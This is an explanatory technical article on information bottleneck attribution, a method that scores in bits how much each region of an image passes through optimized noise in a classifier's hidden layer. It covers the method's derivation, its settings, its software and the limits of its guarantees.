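# Information bottleneck attribution: explaining a prediction by adding optimized noise to a network's hidden layers

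## What is this method for, and what ideas does it rest on?

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. It replaces as much of one hidden layer as possible with random noise while preserving the prediction, and reports in bits how much information each region of the input still passes on. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). Their opening example is a photograph of monkeys and a tree, which VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, labels correctly. The regions over the monkeys' faces carry up to about 3 bits per pixel. The tree carries almost none, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network did not need it to classify the image correctly.

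The coloured overlay that displays these numbers is an attribution map, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the task as dividing the credit or blame for a prediction among the features of its input. People want such maps because a network's weights explain little. VGG-16 has about 138 million of them, and a correct label doesn't reveal whether the network relied on the monkeys or on the kind of branches monkeys tend to sit on.

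Nobody has a correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, so a method's map can't be checked against one. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive. If the map highlights the tracks but not the engine, the network may recognize trains by their tracks, or the map may be wrong. Asking people which parts look important doesn't resolve this, because the question is what the network used. Comparing the map with those of other attribution methods doesn't resolve it either, because the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, because every method assumes something about what it means for a feature to be absent. In IBA, absence means that noise with the same mean and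 variance has replaced an activation.

### Feature maps and image regions

IBA adds noise to a hidden layer, so its scores apply to the image only if positions in that layer correspond to positions in the image. In a convolutional network, they roughly correspond. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. The grid from one filter is called a channel. All the channels of a layer together make up its feature map, and each number in the feature map is an activation. A filter covers only a small area at a time, so the activations at the top left of the grid depend on pixels near the top left of the image.

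Positions in a hidden layer of VGG-16 correspond only roughly to regions of the image. Schulz and colleagues insert the noise after the first convolution of the fourth block. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the feature map at that depth has 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels, or about 400,000 activations. Each position lies over a tile of 8 by 8 pixels but depends on a window of 60 by 60, because every earlier layer widens the area that affects it. Neighbouring positions therefore share most of their pixels. To make the attribution map, they add up the information over the channels at each position and interpolate the grid to the size of the image. A deeper layer usually has a coarser grid, which makes the map blurrier.

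### Bits, nats and noise

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it and reports the result. A friend who is always right conveys 1 bit per toss, one who is wrong 11% of the time conveys half a bit, and one who guesses without looking conveys nothing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of the headline "Amazon is on fire". Words such as "rain" and "tropical" have high mutual information with the forest, while "e-commerce" and "online" have high mutual information with the company, so counting these words in the article shows which Amazon the headline means.

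Base-2 logarithms give information in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the outcome of a fair coin toss contains 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats, of information.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The divergence of a coin that lands heads 89 times in 100 from a fair coin is 0.5 bits. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.68 bits, so KL divergence, unlike an everyday distance, depends on the direction in which it is measured.

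Both calculations gave half a bit because mutual information is an average KL divergence. The KL divergence here measures how far the distribution of the report once the toss is known (89 to 11) lies from the distribution of reports in general (50 to 50), and mutual information is its average over tosses. IBA starts from this form of mutual information, with an activation in place of the toss and its noisy version in place of the report.

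Adding noise limits mutual information. Without noise, an activation could in principle carry unlimited information in its later decimals, because it is a real number. Noise hides small differences between values, so only large ones can be distinguished. If an activation follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance S, and the added noise is independent and Gaussian with variance N, the noisy version carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about the original. When S is fifteen times N, this is 2 bits, enough to identify one of four equally likely levels. When S and N are equal, it is half a bit, and when N is a hundred times S, it is less than a hundredth of a bit.

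Later layers cannot recover information that the noise has removed from a hidden layer, unless that information also reaches them by a path that bypasses the layer. This follows from the data processing inequality. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) states the inequality for compressed representations, which cannot contain more information about a target than the original signal did.

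### The information bottleneck

Any amount of noise will limit information. The harder problem is to keep the part that matters, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave it a general form. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound recording, and it still keeps every word. Shannon's theory of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory, gives the smallest size a signal can have at a given level of distortion, but somebody must first choose the measure of distortion, and that choice already decides which features count. Tishby and colleagues replaced it with a second variable. Let X be the signal, Y the thing one wants to know about it (the words, or the identity of the speaker), and Z a compressed version of X. In the notation that IBA uses, the best Z is the one that achieves

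max I[Y;Z] − β I[X;Z]

where I stands for mutual information and β for the price of each bit that Z keeps about X.

For example, let X be the number rolled on a fair eight-sided die, worth 3 bits, and Y whether that number is odd or even, worth 1 bit. Passing on the whole number scores 1 − 3β, and passing on only whether it is odd or even scores 1 − β. At β = 0.1 the scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so the shorter message is better. Once β exceeds 1, sending nothing is best. IBA fails in the same way when the penalty on information is too large, because the bottleneck then discards everything, including what the network needs to make its prediction.

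(The 1999 paper minimizes I[X;Z] − β I[Y;Z], with β on the other term. A large β there means a detailed representation, whereas in the form above it means a heavily compressed one. Both conventions are still in use.)

For a long time the objective was of little use for neural networks, because computing it exactly is feasible only in special cases, chiefly when all the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the intractable quantities with bounds that a network can compute. Computing I[X;Z] requires p(z), the distribution of the representation over all possible inputs, which would mean integrating over every image the network might receive. Alemi and colleagues replaced p(z) with a simple distribution r(z), which was a standard Gaussian in their experiments. The KL divergence of p(z|x) from r(z),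 averaged over inputs, exceeds the true mutual information by exactly KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)). Since a KL divergence is never negative, this average is an upper bound on the information.

For the other half of the objective, they train a decoder q(y|z) that predicts the label from the representation, and its success gives a lower bound on I[Y;Z]. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimize, averaged over the data:

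−log q(y|z) + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The left term is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, and the right term is the penalty on information. To make training possible, the noise enters as a separate random input whose distribution does not depend on the network's weights, so gradients can pass through the noisy layer as through any other.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bottleneck reduced the error from 1.38% to 1.13% at β = 0.001. The error rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01. Alemi and colleagues explained that the representation then held less than log₂ 10 (around 3.3) bits about the image, which is too little to tell ten digits apart. Their best networks kept on the order of 10 to 100 bits per image, as measured by the upper bound, well above what is needed to identify the digit.

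Such a count overstates the true amount of information more when r(z) is a poor match for the true distribution of z, and IBA inherits this weakness because it uses the same bound. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) improves the approximation only in the term for the label, and keeps Alemi and colleagues' version of the term that penalizes information.

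### Forerunners, and what was new in 2020

Alemi and colleagues wanted classifiers that generalize better and resist manipulated inputs. By 2019 other groups were using the same objective to find which parts of an input matter. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) trained a classifier together with a second network that masks the image by switching each pixel on or off, with a penalty for the information in the remaining pixels. When images contained a small digit that determined the class and larger digits as distractions, the masks mostly left only the small digit visible. But training two networks together can also produce masks that encode the class in which pixels they leave visible. In one experiment they added four solid rectangles to each image, and the masks began to signal the class by which rectangles they showed,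 often without showing the digit. The classifier was about 99% accurate on these images, but random changes to the masks reduced its accuracy to about 33% for some digits. Randomly growing the masks during training largely fixed the problem.

In *InfoMask*, Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019) built a bottleneck into a chest X-ray classifier to locate pneumonia using only a label for each whole image. On average, 44% of the area it marked lay inside boxes that people had drawn around the disease, compared with 34% for the best competing method. However, its false-negative rate was 0.80, so it missed most of what the boxes contained. Like the masks of Zhmoginov and colleagues, this bottleneck must be present while the classifier is trained, so neither approach can explain a network already trained without one.

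Two other methods from 2019 work on a network that is already trained. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) mix each component of the input x with random noise n, y = s·x + (1 − s)·n, and look for the mask s with the smallest total that keeps the classifier's score nearly constant. They also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of components, even approximately, is intractable in the worst case, which supports using heuristics. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to audio and physical simulations in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. IBA uses the same mixing formula in a hidden layer, but with a different penalty. Macdonald and colleagues penalize the size of the mask, regardless of what the components contain, and their result is not measured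 in units of information.

The earlier work closest in spirit is *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which adds Gaussian noise to the vector for each word of a sentence. The noise is made as strong as possible while a chosen hidden state stays close to its original value. If a word tolerates a lot of noise, the layer has discarded most of that word's information, and the paper expresses the amount discarded as an entropy. Guan, Wang and colleagues fit the noise separately for each sentence, without changing the network. They state a different aim, which is to measure how much information about a word a hidden state contains, whether or not the final output depends on it.

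A separate family of methods optimizes a mask over the image's pixels. The mask in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) lowers the probability of the class and, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), blurs only a small part of the image. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area and searches for the smooth mask of that area that maximizes the network's output.

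Schulz and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody before them had done attribution by estimating how much information a network uses. They discuss Macdonald and colleagues but do not cite Guan and colleagues, whose work means the claim holds only in a narrower form. Fitting noise to a frozen network was not new in 2020, and neither was reading the noise as a measure of information. Schulz and colleagues combined these ideas in a new way. They inserted a bottleneck into a hidden layer of a frozen network, fitted it to preserve the prediction itself, and used the information penalty of Alemi and colleagues, which gives scores in bits.

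## How does it decide how much noise each activation gets?

IBA gives each activation in the chosen layer one adjustable number that controls its noise. Gradient descent optimizes all of these numbers together, one image at a time, while the network's weights stay frozen.

### Measuring the activations

The noise has to resemble the activations it replaces, so Schulz and colleagues first measure the values these activations usually take. They run the network on a sample of images and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation at each position in each channel. They do this once for each network and layer and reuse the result for every explanation.

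The README of the IBA software library, which accompanies the paper, uses 5,000 photographs to estimate the mean and variance of the activations. They come from ImageNet, the collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes on which VGG-16 was trained. According to the library's PyTorch documentation, 10,000 images usually give decent estimates. Welford's algorithm updates the mean and variance after each batch, so the library doesn't have to store the activations, of which 10,000 images produce about 4 billion at this layer. Anyone who trains the network further has to repeat the measurement, because the distribution of the activations may have changed.

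### Replacing signal with noise

The bottleneck then computes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where R is the original activation and ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with that activation's own mean μ and variance σ². The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. Suppose an activation averages 2 across images, with a standard deviation of 1, and equals 4 for the image in question. At λ = 0.5, the later layers receive values scattered around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At λ = 0.1 the values centre on 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and they are hard to tell apart from those of an average image.

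The formula shrinks the signal as it adds noise because the later layers were trained on activations of a certain size. If IBA added noise without shrinking the signal, hiding nearly all of the signal would take noise with about ten times its standard deviation. The later layers would then receive values far outside their training range, and the prediction might change because of the size of those values rather than the missing information. When the signal is shrunk, even a fully replaced activation has its usual mean and variance.

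The match is less exact when λ lies between 0 and 1. Schulz and colleagues show in an appendix that Z has the same mean as R only if λ and R are uncorrelated across images, and that the variances generally differ. Even if λ were 0.5 for every image, Z would have half the variance of R, so the later layers would receive activations that vary less than usual.

The bottleneck must also be placed where no information can bypass it. ResNet-50, the second classifier in the paper, groups its 50 weight layers into blocks, and skip connections carry each block's input past its convolutions. Schulz and colleagues therefore insert the bottleneck after block conv3_4, where the skip connection has rejoined the main path. In VGG-16, which has no skip connections, they use conv4_1, the first convolution of the fourth block. The two layers have the same dimensions, with k = 401,408 activations each.

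### Fitting the mask to one image

The optimizer minimizes

L = L_CE + β · L_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy for the class being explained. L_I is the information loss, which is the KL penalty of Alemi and colleagues summed over all the activations. Because this sum has k = 401,408 terms, it is several orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues therefore express β as a multiple of 1/k and prefer β = 10/k. The penalty then equals ten times the average information loss per activation.

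An optimizer can move a parameter to any real value, but λ has to stay between 0 and 1. So the optimizer adjusts a number α for each activation, and the sigmoid function converts it to λ = 1/(1 + e^−α). Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993. The bottleneck initially has practically no effect, and ResNet-50 classifies as accurately with it as without it.

Schulz and colleagues use Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, for 10 steps with a learning rate of 1. That rate is much higher than is usual for training a network, but it is necessary because there are so few steps. Adam rescales its steps, so a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate each time. In 10 steps α can fall from 5 to about −5, which takes λ from 0.993 to 0.007. With a learning rate of 0.1, α would only fall to about 4, where λ is still 0.982 and the activation is almost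 intact.

Because the noise is random, a single evaluation gives an unreliable gradient, so each step averages the results from 10 copies of the image with different noise. One map takes 100 evaluations of the network. Schulz and colleagues compare this amount of computation to that of SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

The information penalty takes effect before the cross-entropy does. At α = 5 the sigmoid is almost flat, so a small change in α barely affects the prediction, but the penalty still decreases steadily as α falls. At β = 10/k, the first steps therefore lower almost every λ. As the noise grows, it reduces the probability of the class, and the cross-entropy gradient pushes some of the α values back up. An activation keeps a high λ only if replacing it with noise would raise the cross-entropy by more than it would lower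 the penalty.

The finished map shows the information loss of each activation, not λ itself. After the losses are summed over channels, bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid, computing each pixel from the nearest grid values. The calculation gives nats, which the library converts to bits. Getting bits per pixel also requires dividing each position's total by 64, the number of pixels in its tile.

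The whole procedure, including a smoothing step explained below, is short:

```
# once for each network and layer
mu, sigma = mean and standard deviation of each activation
            over 5,000 to 10,000 images

# once for each image x and class y
R     = output of the chosen layer for x
alpha = 5 for every activation

repeat 10 times:
    lam  = blur(sigmoid(alpha))
    draw 10 samples of eps from N(mu, sigma²)
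    Z    = lam * R + (1 - lam) * eps           # 10 noisy copies
    CE   = average of -log p(y | Z) over the copies
    info = KL( N(lam*R + (1-lam)*mu, (1-lam)²*sigma²) || N(mu, sigma²) )
    loss = CE + 10 * mean(info)                # same as beta = 10/k
    update alpha with Adam, learning rate 1    # weights stay fixed

map = info under the final mask, summed over channels,
      converted to bits and enlarged to the size of x
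```

The class y in the cross-entropy can be any class, not just the one the network ranks first. Choosing a different class gives a different map for the same image, showing which regions the network could use as evidence for that class.

Two runs on the same image can give slightly different maps because each run samples different noise. Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable, but the map still depends on the noise that seed produces. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) lists this intrinsic randomness among the obstacles to using bottleneck methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

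### Grid artifacts and smoothing

If the optimizer can set every λ independently, the mask tends to form a grid. Most image networks shrink their feature maps from one stage to the next. Some use pooling, which might keep only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square. Others use convolutions with a stride of 2, whose filters move two positions at a time. If such a filter covers only a single position, it reads one position in four and skips the other three. The optimizer can fill the skipped positions with noise without affecting the prediction, so the map shows regularly spaced dots. The dots reflect what the next layer reads, but they come from the network's design and would appear in much the same places for any image.

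To prevent this, Schulz and colleagues blur the mask while they are fitting it:

λ = blur(σₛ, sigmoid(α))

The blur replaces each value with a Gaussian-weighted average of its neighbourhood, with a standard deviation σₛ of one position. If sigmoid(α) is 1 at a single position and 0 around it, the blurred λ at that position is about 0.16. The optimizer therefore can't keep one position at full strength without also keeping its neighbours. In an example from an early layer of ResNet-50, the mask has a clear grid structure without smoothing. With σₛ = 2, the grid disappears and the mask overfits less to small areas.

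When the blur is part of the optimization, the network makes its predictions under the smooth mask, and the scores describe that mask. Blurring only the finished map would hide the grid without changing the mask that produced it. The network would still have made its predictions with noise in three positions out of four, and the blurred map would show information at those positions that they did not pass on. Blurring during optimization also makes each α's gradient depend on the effect of noise at the surrounding positions as well as its own, so neighbouring α values tend to move together.

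Smoothing makes the mask less detailed. One position in these layers corresponds to 8 pixels, so a kernel with a standard deviation of one position blurs the mask over a considerable part of a small object.

### The effect of β and of the layer

Schulz and colleagues report how β affects ResNet-50. The table below gives the average information loss per activation and the top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class scores highest. The last two columns are for the Readout Bottleneck, a variant in which a second network predicts the mask.

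| Setting | Information loss, fitted per image | Top-1 accuracy, fitted per image | Information loss, Readout | Top-1 accuracy, Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 0.760 | – | 0.760 |
| Start (α = 5) | 2.500 | 0.760 | 2.500 | 0.760 |
| β = 0.01/k | 3.174 | 1.000 | 1.822 | 0.761 |
| β = 0.1/k | 0.525 | 0.963 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| β = 1/k | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.735 |
| β = 10/k | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.079 | 0.660 |
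| β = 100/k | 0.019 | 0.427 | 0.023 | 0.302 |

At β = 10/k, the information loss falls to about 4% of its starting value, yet ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 0.760 without the bottleneck to 0.984 with it. The fitted noise therefore corrects at least 93% of the network's errors. The loss contains the correct label, so the optimizer can look for noise that leads the network to that label, even for an image the network would otherwise get wrong. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the network has become a better classifier. Schulz and colleagues attribute the corrections to the removal of evidence against the correct class.

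At β = 100/k, the penalty also removes evidence that the network needs, and accuracy drops to 0.427. From about 1000/k upwards, the map becomes uniform and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. Lowering β has a much milder effect. Schulz and colleagues describe the maps at 0.1/k and 1/k as similar, except that more information passes at 0.1/k. At 0.01/k, the information loss ends above its starting value because the penalty is too weak to stop the optimizer from raising λ beyond 0.993 where this helps the prediction.

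In the table, the accuracy for masks fitted per image dips to 0.963 at 0.1/k, between two settings that both reach 1.000, and the paper gives no reason. The starting value of the information loss, 2.500, is also lower than expected. With α at 5, the formula for the KL divergence gives about twice that, 5.0 nats (7.2 bits) per activation, if the activations vary as much as the estimates of σ imply. Comparisons between rows are therefore more reliable than any single value in these columns.

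The choice of layer mainly affects how sharp the map is. In ResNet-50, each position covers a tile of 8 by 8 pixels after conv3, 16 by 16 after conv4 and 32 by 32 after conv5. A map taken after conv5 has only 7 by 7 positions. Schulz and colleagues advise using a layer that still contains local information. They give the ranges they searched for the learning rate (0.03 to 10), β, the number of steps (1 to 100), the number of copies (1 to 30) and σₛ (0.5 to 2), but no range for the layer.

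They selected these settings with the degradation test, which removes tiles of an image in the order of their scores and tracks the probability of the class. They also used this test as one of the benchmarks for comparing IBA with other methods, which kept the settings their original authors had suggested. This gave IBA some advantage on that test. The advantage from tuning β was probably not large, because the scores at 1/k and 10/k differ by at most 0.002.

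### Predicting the mask with a second network

Fitting a separate mask to each image is slow for millions of images. Schulz and colleagues also offer the Readout Bottleneck, which trains a small network once to predict λ for any image. This network combines feature maps from several depths of the trained classifier, an idea they took from earlier work on predicting where people look in a picture.

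The image first passes through the frozen classifier without noise, and the readout network collects feature maps from several layers. In ResNet-50, these come from the ends of four successive groups of blocks (conv2_3, conv3_4, conv4_6 and conv5_3) and from the final classification layer. The readout network resizes them all to the same grid and applies three convolutional layers whose filters each cover a single position, and a sigmoid turns the output into λ. Each value of λ can still depend on a large part of the image, because the deeper feature maps already summarize wide areas. During training, the image then passes through the classifier a second time with the bottleneck in place. The loss is the same as before, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of the readout network instead of a separate α for each image.

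Schulz and colleagues place this bottleneck earlier than the one they fit per image, at conv2_3 in ResNet-50 and conv3_1 in VGG-16. They train the readout network on the ImageNet training set with β = 10/k, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16 images. The paper's text lists 20 passes over the data, but its table of settings lists 10. Once trained, the network produces each new map from a single pass through the classifier. However, even 10 passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images require as many evaluations as fitting about 128,000 masks individually, so the readout network saves computation only when someone needs a very large number of maps.

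The Readout Bottleneck is faster, but its masks are less closely adapted to each image. At β = 10/k, it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.760 to 0.660, while optimizing a separate mask for each image raises it to 0.984. Part of this gap arises because the readout network doesn't receive the correct label of a new image, so it can't tailor the noise to that label. Accuracy under the Readout Bottleneck is therefore a fairer measure of how much ResNet-50's performance suffers when it has less information. With a very small β, however, accuracy rises slightly, to 0.761.

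The readout network is also tied to the classifier it was built for. Schulz and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the classifier's weights by replacing those weights with random ones. They did not retrain the readout network for this test and warned that its results there meant little. After such a change, fitting a mask per image needs only new estimates of μ and σ. Per-image fitting also allows a choice of class, whereas the readout network takes no class as input and returns one mask per image. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-image version because it performs better and is more flexible.

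### The released software

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues published the scripts for their experiments in *IBA paper code*, separately from the library that most users would install. The library's default settings match the paper's: 10 steps, 10 copies, a learning rate of 1, α starting at 5 and a blur of one position. Its documentation also describes several features that are not in the paper.

The method sets a minimum of 0.01 for the standard deviation of each activation, because some activations hardly vary across the sample of images. The KL divergence measures how many standard deviations an activation lies from its mean, so without the minimum, a tiny deviation in one of these activations could produce an enormous score.

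The library also treats an activation as inactive if it was nonzero for no more than 1% of the sample images. According to the IBA documentation for TensorFlow, the bottleneck sets such activations to zero and counts no information for them. The scores remain consistent because an activation held at zero passes nothing on. But a rare feature can't appear on the map even if the unmodified network relied on it. An activation that responded to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be nonzero for about 0.1% of images, which is below the threshold. Few activations in the middle of a network are likely to be that specialized, though the filter could matter more in deeper layers or for data with rare classes.

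The library multiplies β by the average information loss, while the paper multiplies it by the sum, so β = 10 in the library corresponds to β = 10/k in the paper. Copying 10/k from the paper into the library would make the penalty about 400,000 times too weak. The TensorFlow version has an option that turns this conversion off.

The README's two VGG-16 examples also insert the noise at slightly different points, although both select the first convolution of the fourth block. PyTorch's VGG-16 lists the convolution and the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, as separate layers, so the PyTorch example adds noise before the ReLU. The TensorFlow example uses Keras, where the convolution layer includes the ReLU, so the noise comes after it. Gaussian noise suits the values before the ReLU better, because activations after the ReLU are never negative. Noise added there can make them negative,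 and the next layer then receives values that never occurred in training. The two examples may therefore produce different maps even with identical weights.

The library accepts any loss that the user can compute from the model's output, so it is not limited to image classifiers. The TensorFlow version can also exempt chosen activations from noise, which is useful when shorter sequences contain padding. The library is old, and the newest versions its README lists as supported are PyTorch 1.4.0 and TensorFlow 1.15.0.

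## What does a score in bits mean, and what does a score of zero guarantee?

The scores on an IBA map measure how much information about the original activations gets through the noise, not how much a region reveals about the class. The two can differ enormously. For ResNet-50 at β = 10/k, an average information loss of 0.098 nats per activation adds up to about 57,000 bits per image, while naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10. One reason is that this β penalizes information so lightly that an extra nat is worth keeping if it lowers the cross-entropy by as little as 0.000025. Another is that the score is an approximation that is usually too high.

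### Why the score is an upper bound

IBA starts from the mutual information between the activations R and their noisy version Z:

I[R;Z] = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ]

Here E_R is an average over images. P(Z|R) is the distribution of the noisy values for one image, which is easy to write down because IBA adds the noise. P(Z) is the distribution of those values over all images, which is intractable. Like Alemi and colleagues, Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution, Q(Z). Their Q(Z) is a Gaussian with the mean μ and variance σ² that they measured for each activation.

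To see what the replacement costs, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

log P(Z|R)/P(Z) = log P(Z|R)/Q(Z) − log P(Z)/Q(Z)

Then average everything over images and noise. The left side becomes the mutual information. On the right, log P(Z|R)/Q(Z) becomes an average KL divergence. Because log P(Z)/Q(Z) depends only on Z, its average is simply the KL divergence of P(Z) from Q(Z). The result is

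I[R;Z] = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

IBA uses E_R[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] as its information loss and drops the nonnegative term KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)), so it can overestimate the information but never underestimate it. A poor choice of Q makes the overestimate larger, but the result is still an upper bound.

For example, suppose an activation follows a Gaussian distribution and λ is 0.5 for every image. Signal and noise then have equal variance, so Z carries exactly 0.5 bits about R, but the information loss is 0.64 bits. The extra 0.14 bits is the dropped term, which is above zero because Z has half the variance of Q.

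### The score of a single activation

Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an activation differs from its mean, z = (r − μ)/σ. If an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 3 gives z = 1 and a value of 5 gives z = 3. After IBA adds the noise, the mean is λr + (1 − λ)μ and the standard deviation is (1 − λ)σ. The KL divergence between this Gaussian and Q is, in nats,

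−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1]

Schulz and colleagues don't give this formula, saying only that the divergence is easy to evaluate. It is a special case of an expression in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021). The table gives the results in bits.

| λ | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
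| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |
| 0.993 (start) | 6.50 | 7.21 | 12.91 |

At λ = 0 the score is zero whatever the activation was. As λ approaches 1, the score grows without limit.

The same noise level gives different scores to typical and unusual activations. At λ = 0.5, an activation with z = 1 scores 0.64 bits and one with z = 3 scores 2.08 bits, because an extreme value is easier to tell apart from noise. Even an activation at its mean scores 0.46 bits, because the noisy values cluster more tightly around the mean than usual, which suggests that the original was close to average. A bright area on the map can therefore reflect weak noise, unusual activations or both.

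The paper's starting value of 2.500 is half the 5.000 nats that the formula gives on average, and the formula gives at least 4.51 for any value of z. Converting nats to bits would only widen the gap. Schulz and colleagues also report 2.500 for the Readout Bottleneck, which they place in a different layer, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one layer's activations.

A calculation error could explain it. Using 1 − λ instead of the correct (1 − λ)² for the relative variance of the noise gives 2.500 to three decimals, as does halving the correct result. Both explanations are inferred from the arithmetic, and neither has been confirmed in the code. If the same calculation produced the maps, their scores are roughly half what the formula gives, perhaps including the 3 bits per pixel over the monkeys' faces.

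### An average over images and a map of one image

Mutual information is an average over images, but a map describes a single image. IBA makes the map by evaluating KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)) for that image's activations alone. This value is one of the terms being averaged, and the upper bound applies only to their average.

For a single image the score can be too low. Take the Gaussian activation with λ = 0.5 for every image again, where P(Z) is known and the exact pointwise term can be compared with the score from IBA:

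| Activation | Exact term (bits) | IBA's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| z = 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| z = 3 | 3.39 | 2.08 |

IBA overstates the information in typical activations and understates it in activations more than about 1.3 standard deviations from the mean. Schulz and colleagues conclude that their methods give an upper bound on the information each region provides. Their derivation supports this for the average over many images, but not for each region of each map.

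### What the Gaussian and independence assumptions do

P(Z|R) is exactly Gaussian because IBA adds Gaussian noise to a fixed value, so the Gaussian assumption concerns only Q. Schulz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because activations after linear or convolutional layers tend to follow a Gaussian distribution. It probably fits less well at ResNet-50's bottleneck, which comes after a ReLU.

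Q also treats all activations as independent, so IBA can score each one separately and add up the scores. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that activations generally aren't independent, but point out that assuming so only overestimates the information.

The overestimate can be large. If all 512 channels at one position contained the same Gaussian value, each with its own noise at λ = 0.5, together they would carry about 4.5 bits about it, because each additional copy adds less than the one before. IBA would count 0.64 bits for every channel, or 327 bits in total. Real channels aren't copies of each other, but their filters often respond to related patterns, and neighbouring positions share most of their pixels. Zhang and colleagues add that the overestimate is larger in layers closer to the input, which is one reason they developed InputIBA, a version that scores the input itself.

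### What follows from a zero

At λ = 0, the later layers receive noise that is unrelated to the image. A score of zero guarantees that the network can predict the class without the information at that location in the hidden layer, provided it still predicts the class with the noise in place. If β is so high that the network no longer predicts the class, a low score doesn't show that the network could do without a region. Anyone reading a map should therefore also check the class probability with the noise in place. The IBA library's `restrict_flow` function allows this check by running the network with the fitted noise switched on.

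Scores are never exactly zero in practice, because λ falls only to about 0.007 in 10 steps. For typical activations, this leaves about 0.05 bits across the 512 channels of one position, or less than a thousandth of a bit per pixel, which looks empty on a map whose scale goes up to 3 bits. Schulz and colleagues prove their guarantee for a score of zero, but in their abstract they extend it to regions "scored close to zero", and they apply it to the tree behind the monkeys.

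Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. If the scores in a region add up to T nats, replacing the whole region with noise can change the average probability of the class by at most √(T/2). This bound guarantees a change of less than 10 percentage points only if T is below 0.02 nats.

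One position at λ = 0.007 has 0.034 nats, which allows a change of up to 13 percentage points. A background of 100 such positions, about an eighth of the map, has 3.4 nats. The limit then exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any change. This is a worst case, and in most images the prediction would probably stay the same. To check this for a large area that scores close to zero, one has to set λ to 0 throughout the area and run the network again.

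Even if a region scores exactly zero, the network might still use information from it when no noise is added, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the guarantee weaker than the one they seem to call for in their introduction, where they object that existing methods can't guarantee that a network ignores a locomotive with a low score. If IBA gave the locomotive zero and the tracks a high score, the tracks would be sufficient evidence for the label. But the network might still use the locomotive whenever it is visible, since the optimizer can discard evidence that repeats what it has already kept.

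Evidence against the class also tends to score near zero. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the cat may lower the probability of "dog". When the optimizer fits the mask for "dog", replacing the cat with noise reduces both the cross-entropy and the information penalty, so the cat scores near zero even though it affected the original prediction.

A score of zero also applies to a location in the hidden layer, not to the pixels underneath it. The windows of neighbouring positions overlap, so in VGG-16 a pixel away from the edge of the image affects between 49 and 64 positions. If only the position directly above the pixel is noise, information about the pixel can still reach the later layers through the others. All of these positions must be noise to block it, which happens only for pixels well inside a large area of zeros.

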